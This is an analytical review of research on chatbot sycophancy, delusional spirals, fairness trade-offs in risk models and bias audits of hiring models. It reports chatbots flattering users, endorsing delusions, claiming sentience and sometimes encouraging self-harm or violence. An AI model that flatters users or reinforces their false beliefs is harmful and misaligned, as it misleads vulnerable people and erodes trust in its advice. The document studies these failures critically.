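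The same selection helps her when she voices the true belief. The chatbot then supports the false one only if both facts point toward danger, which happens 16 percent of the time. If she is 50 percent confident, the chatbot supports the false belief 40 percent of the time on average, no more often than an impartial chatbot would. More generally, if she holds the false belief with confidence *q* and the chatbot is always sycophantic, the share of replies that support it is 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*). This exceeds one half once *q* passes about 71 percent. Hearing three more facts for the false belief than against it raises her confidence in it from 50 to 77 percent. From there she tends to grow more confident in it, even though every fact the chatbot gives her is true.

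This tipping point is higher with a less sycophantic chatbot, at about 92 percent when π = 0.5. Below roughly π = 0.42 there is no tipping point, so she needs a run of bad luck to reach 99 percent. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later model, makes a similar idea explicit by giving the user two stable states of opinion, one of them delusional. It criticizes earlier work for explaining the switch between beliefs with heuristic arguments and case studies.

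### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user. She now knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and works out both π and the truth about vaccines from what she hears. The table compares the four combinations with the baseline, a chatbot that is always impartial.

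| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Significantly more spirals at every π from 0.1 up, reaching half of conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer than without a warning, but significantly above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer than with invented facts, but significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1 | Fewer than without a warning, but significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 up |

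Both remedies helped, but neither fully solved the problem. If the chatbot flatters her nearly all the time, the warned user notices, discounts what it says and stays near 50 percent. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous because she still takes its replies seriously. For warned users, the truthful chatbot was worse than the one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect this is because choosing selectively among true facts is harder to detect statistically. They compare the result to a known result in economics, that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

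In two well-known cases, users came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to get worse. One was Torres, and the other was Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

The model includes only one yes-or-no belief, and the researchers chose its settings arbitrarily, though they say the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. They treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems right within the conversation, but a real user, unlike the simulated one, can also close the window or ask a friend. The model also doesn't explain why people withdraw from their friends. It does show that a spiral can happen even if the chatbot never lies and the user's only reasoning error, if any, is trusting the chatbot too much.

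### The same effect in people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a closely related mechanism on 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the hidden rule behind them. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence, and received new sequences from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". If the chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the sequence fits both that guess and the real rule, so the person learns nothing new.

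When the chatbot offered even numbers at random, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell 56.8 points on a 100-point scale. With the default chatbot, which had no instructions about what examples to give, only 5.9 percent found it, and confidence rose 5.4 points. Results were about the same when the chatbot was explicitly told to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4 percent finding the rule and confidence rising 9.5 points.

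More people in the random group dropped out before the final confidence rating, which may distort that comparison somewhat. The task was also a puzzle that took about five minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. Batista and Griffiths note that real convictions could be harder to shift because people hold them more strongly. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer, even when it tells them nothing false.

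### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues studied real spirals in chat logs they collected through a survey and from the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They kept only the 19 logs that showed signs of delusion. In one, the chatbot gave a mistaken explanation of physics, and the user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future. The chatbot flattered the user for deciding to notify space agencies.

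After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then went through all 391,562 messages. It read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted. A score of seven usually counted as a match, while codes about self-harm and violence required a nine. Some of the main results were:

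| Code | How often it applied |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

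To check the coding, human raters judged 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.613 among the humans and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. In the 280 messages that were drawn at random, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25, with 19 in common. The model therefore probably overcounts, perhaps by a factor of two on average, though its accuracy varied considerably between codes.

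The headline figure for sycophancy needs similar care. The paper reports it in more than 80 percent of chatbot messages, but the caption of its chart gives more than 70 percent. Both figures count restating what the user said as sycophancy, although any good listener does this too.

The logs also contain replies that few people would defend. Two researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. When users voiced violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases according to one passage of the paper and in 17 percent according to another. A content filter could in principle catch messages like these, but it would have much less evidence of harm in the thousands of messages that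 merely told someone their idea was important.

The study relied on volunteers who had come to harm, and it has no comparison group. Chatbots may restate and praise just as often in conversations that end well, and the researchers say their codes aren't unique to delusional conversations. One person's log supplied 31 percent of the messages. Messages expressing romantic interest tended to come before much longer conversations, but that could mean either that romance keeps people talking or that people who talk for hours become attached.

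### Who leads whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found evidence that the chatbot influences the user's delusions rather than only echoing a user who would have become deluded anyway. They used logs from 19 people collected in the same project and labeled every message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then fitted two statistical models, one in which influence ran both ways and one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. The two-way model fitted the data far better.

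At first, the user influenced the chatbot more than four times as strongly as the chatbot influenced the user, but the user's influence faded so quickly that it was the weaker of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. A user might introduce an idea once, and the chatbot could keep it going by staying consistent with what it had already said, which is desirable in most conversations.

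This is evidence about timing. If delusional chatbot messages help predict later delusional user messages, the chatbot may be influencing the user, but something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could be causing both. An experiment to settle the question would involve deliberately encouraging people's delusions, so no ethics board would approve it.

### How common such cases are

The best clinical evidence from 2026 comes from a single American medical center. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They read the notes that mentioned AI in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse in 28 patients,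 or about one in 7,700 of the people whose notes were searched.

Seventeen of the 28 people were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six more, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Clinicians recorded 24 of the cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use was growing over the same period, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the new model from that of wider use.

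A Danish study led by Østergaard covered roughly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Futurism. PsyPost reports that 38 of them had suffered potentially harmful consequences from chatbot use, most commonly worsening delusions, which affected 11 patients. The rate for delusions alone is about one patient in 4,900, reasonably close to the Vanderbilt figure given how differently the two health systems work.

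Neither number measures the risk to an ordinary chatbot user, because both studies counted only people already in psychiatric care, and only cases in which a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. Aarhus University's *New research*, an article about the Danish study, describes the recorded cases as only the tip of the iceberg. That is likely, since few clinicians routinely ask about chatbots, but nobody knows how many cases go unrecorded.

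Causation is even harder to establish. Østergaard concludes that his case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The patient had no psychiatric history, which makes the case stronger evidence than most, but a first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood, with or without a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, holds that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The evidence makes it quite plausible that chatbots worsen delusions in people who are already becoming ill, but only a handful of cases support the claim that they create delusions in healthy people.

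### Stretching "tampering" to cover beliefs

A defender of STRIDE could say, as Kohnfelder himself has, that the checklist exists to start a discussion and was never a complete list of harms. On this view, a team that gets to the tampering row, asks about users' beliefs and ends up discussing sycophancy has used STRIDE well. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) proposes a new threat modeling method but keeps STRIDE as the step that draws out threats. Beyer similarly doesn't regard gaps that STRIDE leaves in other areas as defects within the job it was designed for.

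This is fair to STRIDE's inventors, but a prompt still has to bring the right problem to mind. An analyst who follows the standard method checks the people on the diagram only for spoofing and repudiation, and so never considers tampering with a user. Beyer observes that LINDDUN, a privacy checklist modeled on STRIDE, gets its analytical power from its list of threats rather than its diagrams. If that is true of privacy, analysts using a list without an entry for false beliefs will probably miss sycophancy unless one of them is already worried about it.

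The team could add the entry by treating the user's beliefs as a data store and sycophancy as tampering with it. STRIDE's definition of integrity leaves room for this, because it requires that people change data only in appropriate ways. Stretching the category like this is useful because it puts the user's state of mind on the diagram, gives the problem a place in a process the team already follows, and prompts questions about what reinforces the belief, such as a memory that carries a delusion from one conversation to the next.

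The team would have trouble deciding whether tampering has occurred. An engineer can compare a file with a trusted copy or look up who had permission to change it, but there is no trusted copy of a person's beliefs. Checking whether the chatbot's statements are true wouldn't reveal tampering, because Chandra and colleagues' truthful chatbot would pass. Checking for permission wouldn't reveal it either, since Østergaard's patient asked for the chatbot's opinion and presumably welcomed it. Teachers and psychiatrists also change people's beliefs, sometimes against strong resistance, and a friend who had talked the patient out of his stock market theory would have altered the same "data".

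Engineers normally address tampering with access controls and digital signatures, but these do nothing about a flattering answer from the genuine chatbot. The wider meaning of tampering is useful as a reminder in a meeting, but to use it as a test, the team would need a standard for acceptable influence, which STRIDE doesn't supply.

### When authorization isn't safety

Security specialists also have reason to doubt that permitted actions are safe. Beyer lists "authorisation equals safety" among the assumptions that older threat modeling methods inherited, meaning that if every permission check passes, the system must be behaving correctly. In the $1.5 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, people authorised to approve transactions approved an attacker's transaction because someone had tampered with the interface they were using.

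Beyer separates authorization, a check on a single action, from authority, what someone in a given role can bring about. The analyst asks what an actor can cause as well as whether each action is allowed. The analyst also writes down the system's critical invariants, the properties that must always stay true, and ranks threats by the damage they would do to those invariants.

Beyer developed the method for blockchain projects and other organizations with decentralized control, and hasn't yet tested it in a controlled study. Its cases mostly involve someone malicious, compromised or deceived, but both ideas apply fairly well to chatbots. A chatbot has permission to say almost anything, so checking whether a reply is allowed reveals little. Asking what months of replies could cause readily identifies delusional spirals as a risk.

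Chandra and colleagues' model also suggests the invariant that the evidence a chatbot presents should not depend on which side the user has taken. An impartial chatbot satisfies this by definition, and the random sequences in Batista and Griffiths's experiment satisfied it too. A tester could check it by asking the same factual question twice, once as a believer and once as a doubter, and comparing the evidence in the answers.

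The rule would need exceptions for users who want a debate speech or short story that fits their side. It would also miss part of what Mehta and colleagues found, because a chatbot could give believers and doubters the same evidence at the start of a conversation and still, hundreds of messages later, build on a delusion it had endorsed.

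## Assets when people disagree about what to protect

A threat model starts from a list of assets. In security, the system's owner decides what goes on the list, but it seldom matters who decides, because users usually agree with the owner about what counts as damage. For example, Fabrikam and its salespeople both want accurate sales figures, and a chatbot's developer and users both want to keep strangers out of the chatbot's memory.

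People may disagree about what to protect when the asset is a person's judgment or a group's fair treatment. Some users like the flattery that misleads them. Two reasonable definitions of fairness can be impossible to satisfy at the same time. A developer may earn money from behavior that puts its users at risk.

### Users who prefer the harm

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how flattering advice affects people who have quarreled with someone. The researchers first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

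The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read one of four dilemmas from the forum, imagined it was their own, and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the community. The second experiment also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's behavior either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

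The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, reply from "a person" or "an AI" (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
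| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants liked the AI's flattery, which made them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Many called the AI objective or fair, and they did so about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't. If a developer had asked its users whether the advice was good, they would therefore have rated the flattering model higher.

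Whether these people were worse off is less certain. In the imagined dilemmas, Reddit users had judged that they owed an apology. When the researchers used other judges, they got similar results for how often models side with the user, but they caution that the norms are American. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Those results show that flattery changed people's judgment, but not how often the change was for the worse. The researchers compared the flattering model with one that condemned the user, so some of the difference may come from the condemnation.

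In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of a chatbot, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering version 54.6 percent of the time. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

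In a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effect is small, but it could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

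People's preferences about chatbots depend on when someone asks. This complicates the defense a developer could offer, that adults are entitled to the chatbot they prefer. Before any conversation, participants in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies said they wanted emotional support and validation mainly from people close to them, and much less from an AI. After a conversation, people rated the flattering chatbot higher for providing both. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly warns that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer while using it. An analyst who lists "what the user wants" as an asset has to decide which of these wants to protect.

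Alignment research often avoids this decision by treating preferences as values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because they searched for papers that cited four influential ones, all closely tied to training models on human preferences. If a value is just whatever people choose, a chatbot that flatters people who choose flattery is aligned, and Cheng and colleagues' results don't describe a failure.

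Smart and colleagues also object that researchers rarely say whose values they mean. This matters even when a chatbot advises someone about a quarrel with a friend. The friend who never gets an apology isn't a user, doesn't appear on the data flow diagram, and had no say in which chatbot gave the advice.

There is also evidence that flattery does limited damage. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's average accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened its tendency to make people's choices more alike, but there was little sign that users' choices pushed the market toward more harmful flattery. These findings are less reassuring about personal conflicts, where the model has heard only one side, than about factual questions, where useful information can outweigh the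 flattery.

### Two kinds of fairness that exclude each other

People who agree that a system should be fair can still want incompatible things from it. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

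Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this can happen. Take a lender whose model flags applicants it expects to default. Four quantities describe how well it works for any group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that would default.
- Precision is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- Recall is the share of defaulters that the model flags.
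- The false positive rate is the share of people who would have repaid that the model flags anyway.

Once the first three are fixed, so is the fourth:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The formula comes from counting people. The model correctly flags a share of the group equal to *p* × recall. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by the share who would have repaid, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

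Suppose precision and recall are 0.8 in each of two groups of 100 applicants, but half of group A would default and only a fifth of group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the model flags (recall 0.8) | 40 | 16 |
| All applicants the model flags (precision 0.8) | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Would have repaid | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

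A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan as one in the other group, although the model is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of defaulters in each.

The lender can equalize the false positive rates only by creating another difference between the groups. It could wrongly flag 16 reliable borrowers in group B instead of 4, raising that group's rate to match group A's 20 percent, but then only half of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80 percent in group A. Or it could lower group A's rate to 5 percent while keeping 80 percent of its flags there correct, but it would then catch only 20 percent of that group's defaulters.

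Predictive parity, which requires equal precision, conflicts with error rate balance, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions. The first, calibration, requires a score of 30 percent to mean a 30 percent chance in each group. The second requires people who would repay to get the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who would default. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those exceptions.

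Some of these conflicts have a sensible answer once the purpose is clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates across groups for decisions about detention, because a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal rates of missed cases across groups may matter more. A doctor who applies one cutoff to every patient needs a calibrated score.

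The résumé screener is a harder case because the employer may want to select equal shares of both groups and also want a given score to mean the same thing in each. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that no score can do both when the groups' base rates differ. It also proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares an average across the two groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, some average not on the list will differ even when every listed criterion is satisfied.

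This result only partly undermines checklists. The criterion that fails may be one nobody has a reason to care about, and the same paper shows that well-chosen criteria steadily shrink the largest difference that can remain. But a team can't settle the matter by adding every definition of fairness to its list of assets.

### What Amsterdam chose to protect

The city of Amsterdam had to make this choice when it built a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version:

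| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of people with sound applications that it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the last measure but against Dutch applicants by the middle one. Judging from the figures, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labeled as deserving investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. Those labels came from past investigations, and caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants. The base rates that force the trade-off may therefore contain some of the bias the city wanted to remove.

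Because an unwarranted investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, the city decided that the same share of each group should be wrongly flagged. It reweighted the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. But the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, as the mathematics predicts, and full-time parents fared worse. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was not much more reliable than caseworkers at finding problems. The city shelved the model that November.

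### Owners who profit from the risk

A company that loses its customers' data usually suffers too, so it has some reason to protect what they want protected. But a company can also benefit from engagement that harms its users. The Decoder reports that under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the share of users who returned each day and each week became the main measure of success. Østergaard's patient, who used ChatGPT intensively for weeks as he became manic, would have raised that share.

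An honest threat model for ChatGPT would list people's continued use of it as an asset for OpenAI and compulsive use as a harm to users. Reminders to take a break protect users from that harm but damage the company's asset. OpenAI has added such reminders, but it was also under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes a line from the same investigation saying that people used the safer chatbot less.

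Lawsuits may change what developers have a financial interest in protecting. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that it has industry-leading protections for younger users and that no system can be perfect. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Penalties on that scale would give a developer a financial reason to treat heavy use as a risk, but only where it leads to harms that courts recognize.

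### Better lists of assets

One fix is to add abstract assets to the list, as Microsoft's 2026 guidance does with user trust. This prompts teams to consider trust, but trust is a poor target. In Cheng and colleagues' first and third experiments, people trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9 percent more than the critical one. A team that measured trust with a survey and tried to protect it would therefore keep the flattery. The team should protect trust that the chatbot deserves, and to measure that, it needs to know whether the advice was good.

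A more thorough repair starts with the person at risk. Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *Children Are Not the Enemy*, propose "child-fit" threat modeling for any system that children are likely to use. It keeps STRIDE and similar checklists but changes what goes into them:

- Assets include a child's attention, relationships, privacy and ability to stop using the product, and these can suffer even if nobody breaks into anything.
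- Adversaries include careless friends, parents who misuse monitoring tools, and recommendation systems that nobody designed to do harm.
- The attack surface is any feature through which someone can contact or monitor a child, or make the child visible to others. A parental dashboard can therefore be part of it.

An analyst using this method would treat compulsive use as a security failure and look for its causes in notifications and streaks. One of the paper's examples is an AI companion that encourages a child to depend on it because its developer optimized it for engagement. The method handles the conflict over revenue better than a longer list would, because it makes the child's welfare a requirement that the developer can't simply trade for retention.

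It works for children partly because most people accept that adults may sometimes overrule a child's preferences. Torres was an adult, and a developer that overruled him for his own good would need a different justification. Even with children, people can disagree about what counts as protection. Ramokapane and colleagues want protection and participation to support each other, but they also describe web filters that keep LGBTQ teenagers from health information and crisis support, and parents and teenagers may disagree about whether such a filter protects anyone. The proposal is also untested. It offers an invented example and a research agenda, and leaves open how to decide what is appropriate at each age.

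*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) grounds its list of harms in ethics to try to avoid arbitrary choices. It sorts 66 types of harm into 11 categories and rates each category against 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism, deontology and the ethics of care. A category gets 3 points if a theory opposes it directly, 2 if indirectly, 1 if only under certain conditions, and 0 if the theory is neutral. Nine categories average at least 2, which Khan and Prithula call a strong consensus. Physical or medical harm scores highest at 2.91, and psychological harm scores 2.45. Algorithmic discrimination against individuals falls in the financial and occupational category, which scores 1.91, only a "moderate" consensus.

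The list helps people remember harms they might otherwise miss. It includes social isolation and the exploitation of psychological vulnerability, both missing from STRIDE, and a separate list of who can suffer harm covers groups as well as individuals. The claim of consensus is weaker, because the statistical test behind it checks only whether the average score differs from zero. The test can rule out the view that the theories are all neutral about, say, financial harm, but few people held that view.

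Agreeing that something is harmful also doesn't help much when two harms compete. Even if every theory on the list objected to wrongly refusing a loan, the lender would still have to decide whether to equalize precision or false positive rates. Khan and Prithula want to weigh harms by how long they last, whether they can be reversed and who suffers them. Those weights would make the choice easier to inspect, but somebody would still have to set them.

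### Security has trade-offs too

A security engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. A bank that locks an account after several wrong passwords protects the customer's money but makes the account less available. Some security disputes are also about values. Ramokapane and colleagues recount Apple's plan to scan users' devices for known images of child sexual abuse before they reached its cloud storage. Many security researchers objected that the scanning would undermine encryption and that others could use it for different kinds of surveillance. The researchers could use their expertise to determine what scanning would do to encryption, but not how much privacy a society should give up to find abusers.

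Still, most everyday security trade-offs are easier. A customer who can't get into an account knows it and complains, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering advice more highly. The customer also benefits from the lock that causes the inconvenience, because it protects their own account. But when the lender equalizes its false positive rates by wrongly refusing more people in group B, those people lose loans for the sake of a kind of fairness that doesn't benefit them.

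Better engineering helps with some of these conflicts but not all. If the lender raised precision and recall from 0.8 to 0.95, the false positive rate would fall from 20 to 5 percent in group A and from 5 to 1.25 percent in group B. The lender would wrongly reject far fewer reliable borrowers, but it would still be four times as likely to reject one in group A as one in group B. And a chatbot that became better at understanding people could flatter them more convincingly.

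For each disputed asset, a threat model can at least record the choice, who would bear the loss, who decided to accept it, and how to measure whether the decision is working. Amsterdam had done most of this before its pilot. Its preferred definition of fairness was open to argument, but the city had committed to that definition and measured the model against it, so officials could see that the model was failing by their own standard.

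## Detecting bias that no single output shows

Amsterdam's officials learned that their model was failing by comparing its errors across groups. They could not have learned this from any single welfare file, because a model that wrongly flags one woman may have made an ordinary mistake. To find out whether it treats women and men differently, officials have to compare the rates at which it flags them.

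Group bias is a property of many outputs, each of which may look defensible, whereas a single working exploit is usually enough to prove a security vulnerability. If an engineer plants a false preference in a chatbot's memory even once, that shows the attack is possible, whatever happened in millions of other conversations. The engineer can also save the exploit and run it again after the repair to confirm that it fails.

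### A five-point gap

Suppose a résumé screener passes 50 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. For every 100 applicants in the second group, the bias adds a net five rejections (55 instead of 50), but nothing in the files shows which rejections it caused. A reviewer who opened any of the 55 files would probably find some weakness that seemed to justify the rejection.

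To find the gap, a tester has to compare pass rates, and pass rates also vary by luck. A standard formula gives the number of applicants the tester needs from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a gap of this size. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and comes to 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. Dividing that by the squared gap, 0.0025, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,560 applicants per group.

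An employer that gets 100 applicants a month from each group would need almost 16 months to collect that many, and the vendor might replace the model in the meantime. Even with the full sample, the test would miss the gap one time in five. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the sample needed.

The screener would also pass the best-known American check, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb from federal guidelines issued in 1978, a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 45/50, or 0.9, and the second group's pass rate would have to fall below 40 percent for the screener to fail. Because the rule uses a ratio, the same five-point gap would fail at a more selective employer that passed 15 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count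 if it is both statistically and practically significant, but a team that checked only the ratio would approve this screener.

### Matched pairs

The calculation assumed that the two groups were equally qualified, but real applicants may not be. An auditor can avoid the problem by writing the applications. In a matched-pair audit, the screener receives the same résumé twice, once with a name common in one group and once with a name common in the other. If the decisions differ, the cause is either the name or randomness in the model.

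Pairing also reduces the sample size needed. Much of the random variation in an ordinary comparison comes from differences between applicants, and these cancel out when a strong résumé passes under both names or a weak one fails under both. Only discordant pairs, in which the two versions get different decisions, provide evidence about bias.

Suppose 10 percent of pairs are discordant, with only the first name passing in 7.5 percent of all pairs and only the second in 2.5 percent. The gap is still five points, but the measure of chance variation falls from 0.4975 to 0.0975, which is the discordant share minus the squared gap (0.10 − 0.0025). The same formula then gives about 306 pairs, or 612 screenings instead of 3,120. The saving depends on how consistent the screener is. If its two decisions on the same résumé were as unrelated as its decisions on two different applicants, half the pairs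 would be discordant and the auditor would need 1,560 pairs.

Economists developed this method to test human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a literature review by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Language models are much faster to test, because an auditor can give them thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

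### What recent audits found

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates matched to real job postings, with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name in each pair, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It invited only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 of them and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443, so its invitation rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-sounding names. Chance could explain the result in any one pair, but it almost certainly doesn't explain a split this uneven across 1,396 pairs.

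The table shows some of the results. A positive number means that the model favored White or male names.

| Model | Release | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

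None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine significantly favored Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The reversal between generations therefore rests on a single early model. Judging from the overall callback rates, 26 of the audit's 27 race and gender comparisons would pass the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called men back about 79 percent as often as women.

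Keita and colleagues got a different result on gender when they asked models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, presenting the candidate as a man or a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups without changing the qualifications or past jobs. Five models estimated salaries in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. For individual résumés, the female version sometimes got the higher estimate.

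In the first audit, GPT-4o mini favored women for callbacks. In the second, acting as the ordinary recruiter, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. These results could both be right, because a model can invite more women to interview and still estimate lower salaries for them. The cues also differed. Besides changing names, the second audit described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". A language model had supplied those words, and no human raters had checked them. When Keita and colleagues gave 300 résumés identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap.

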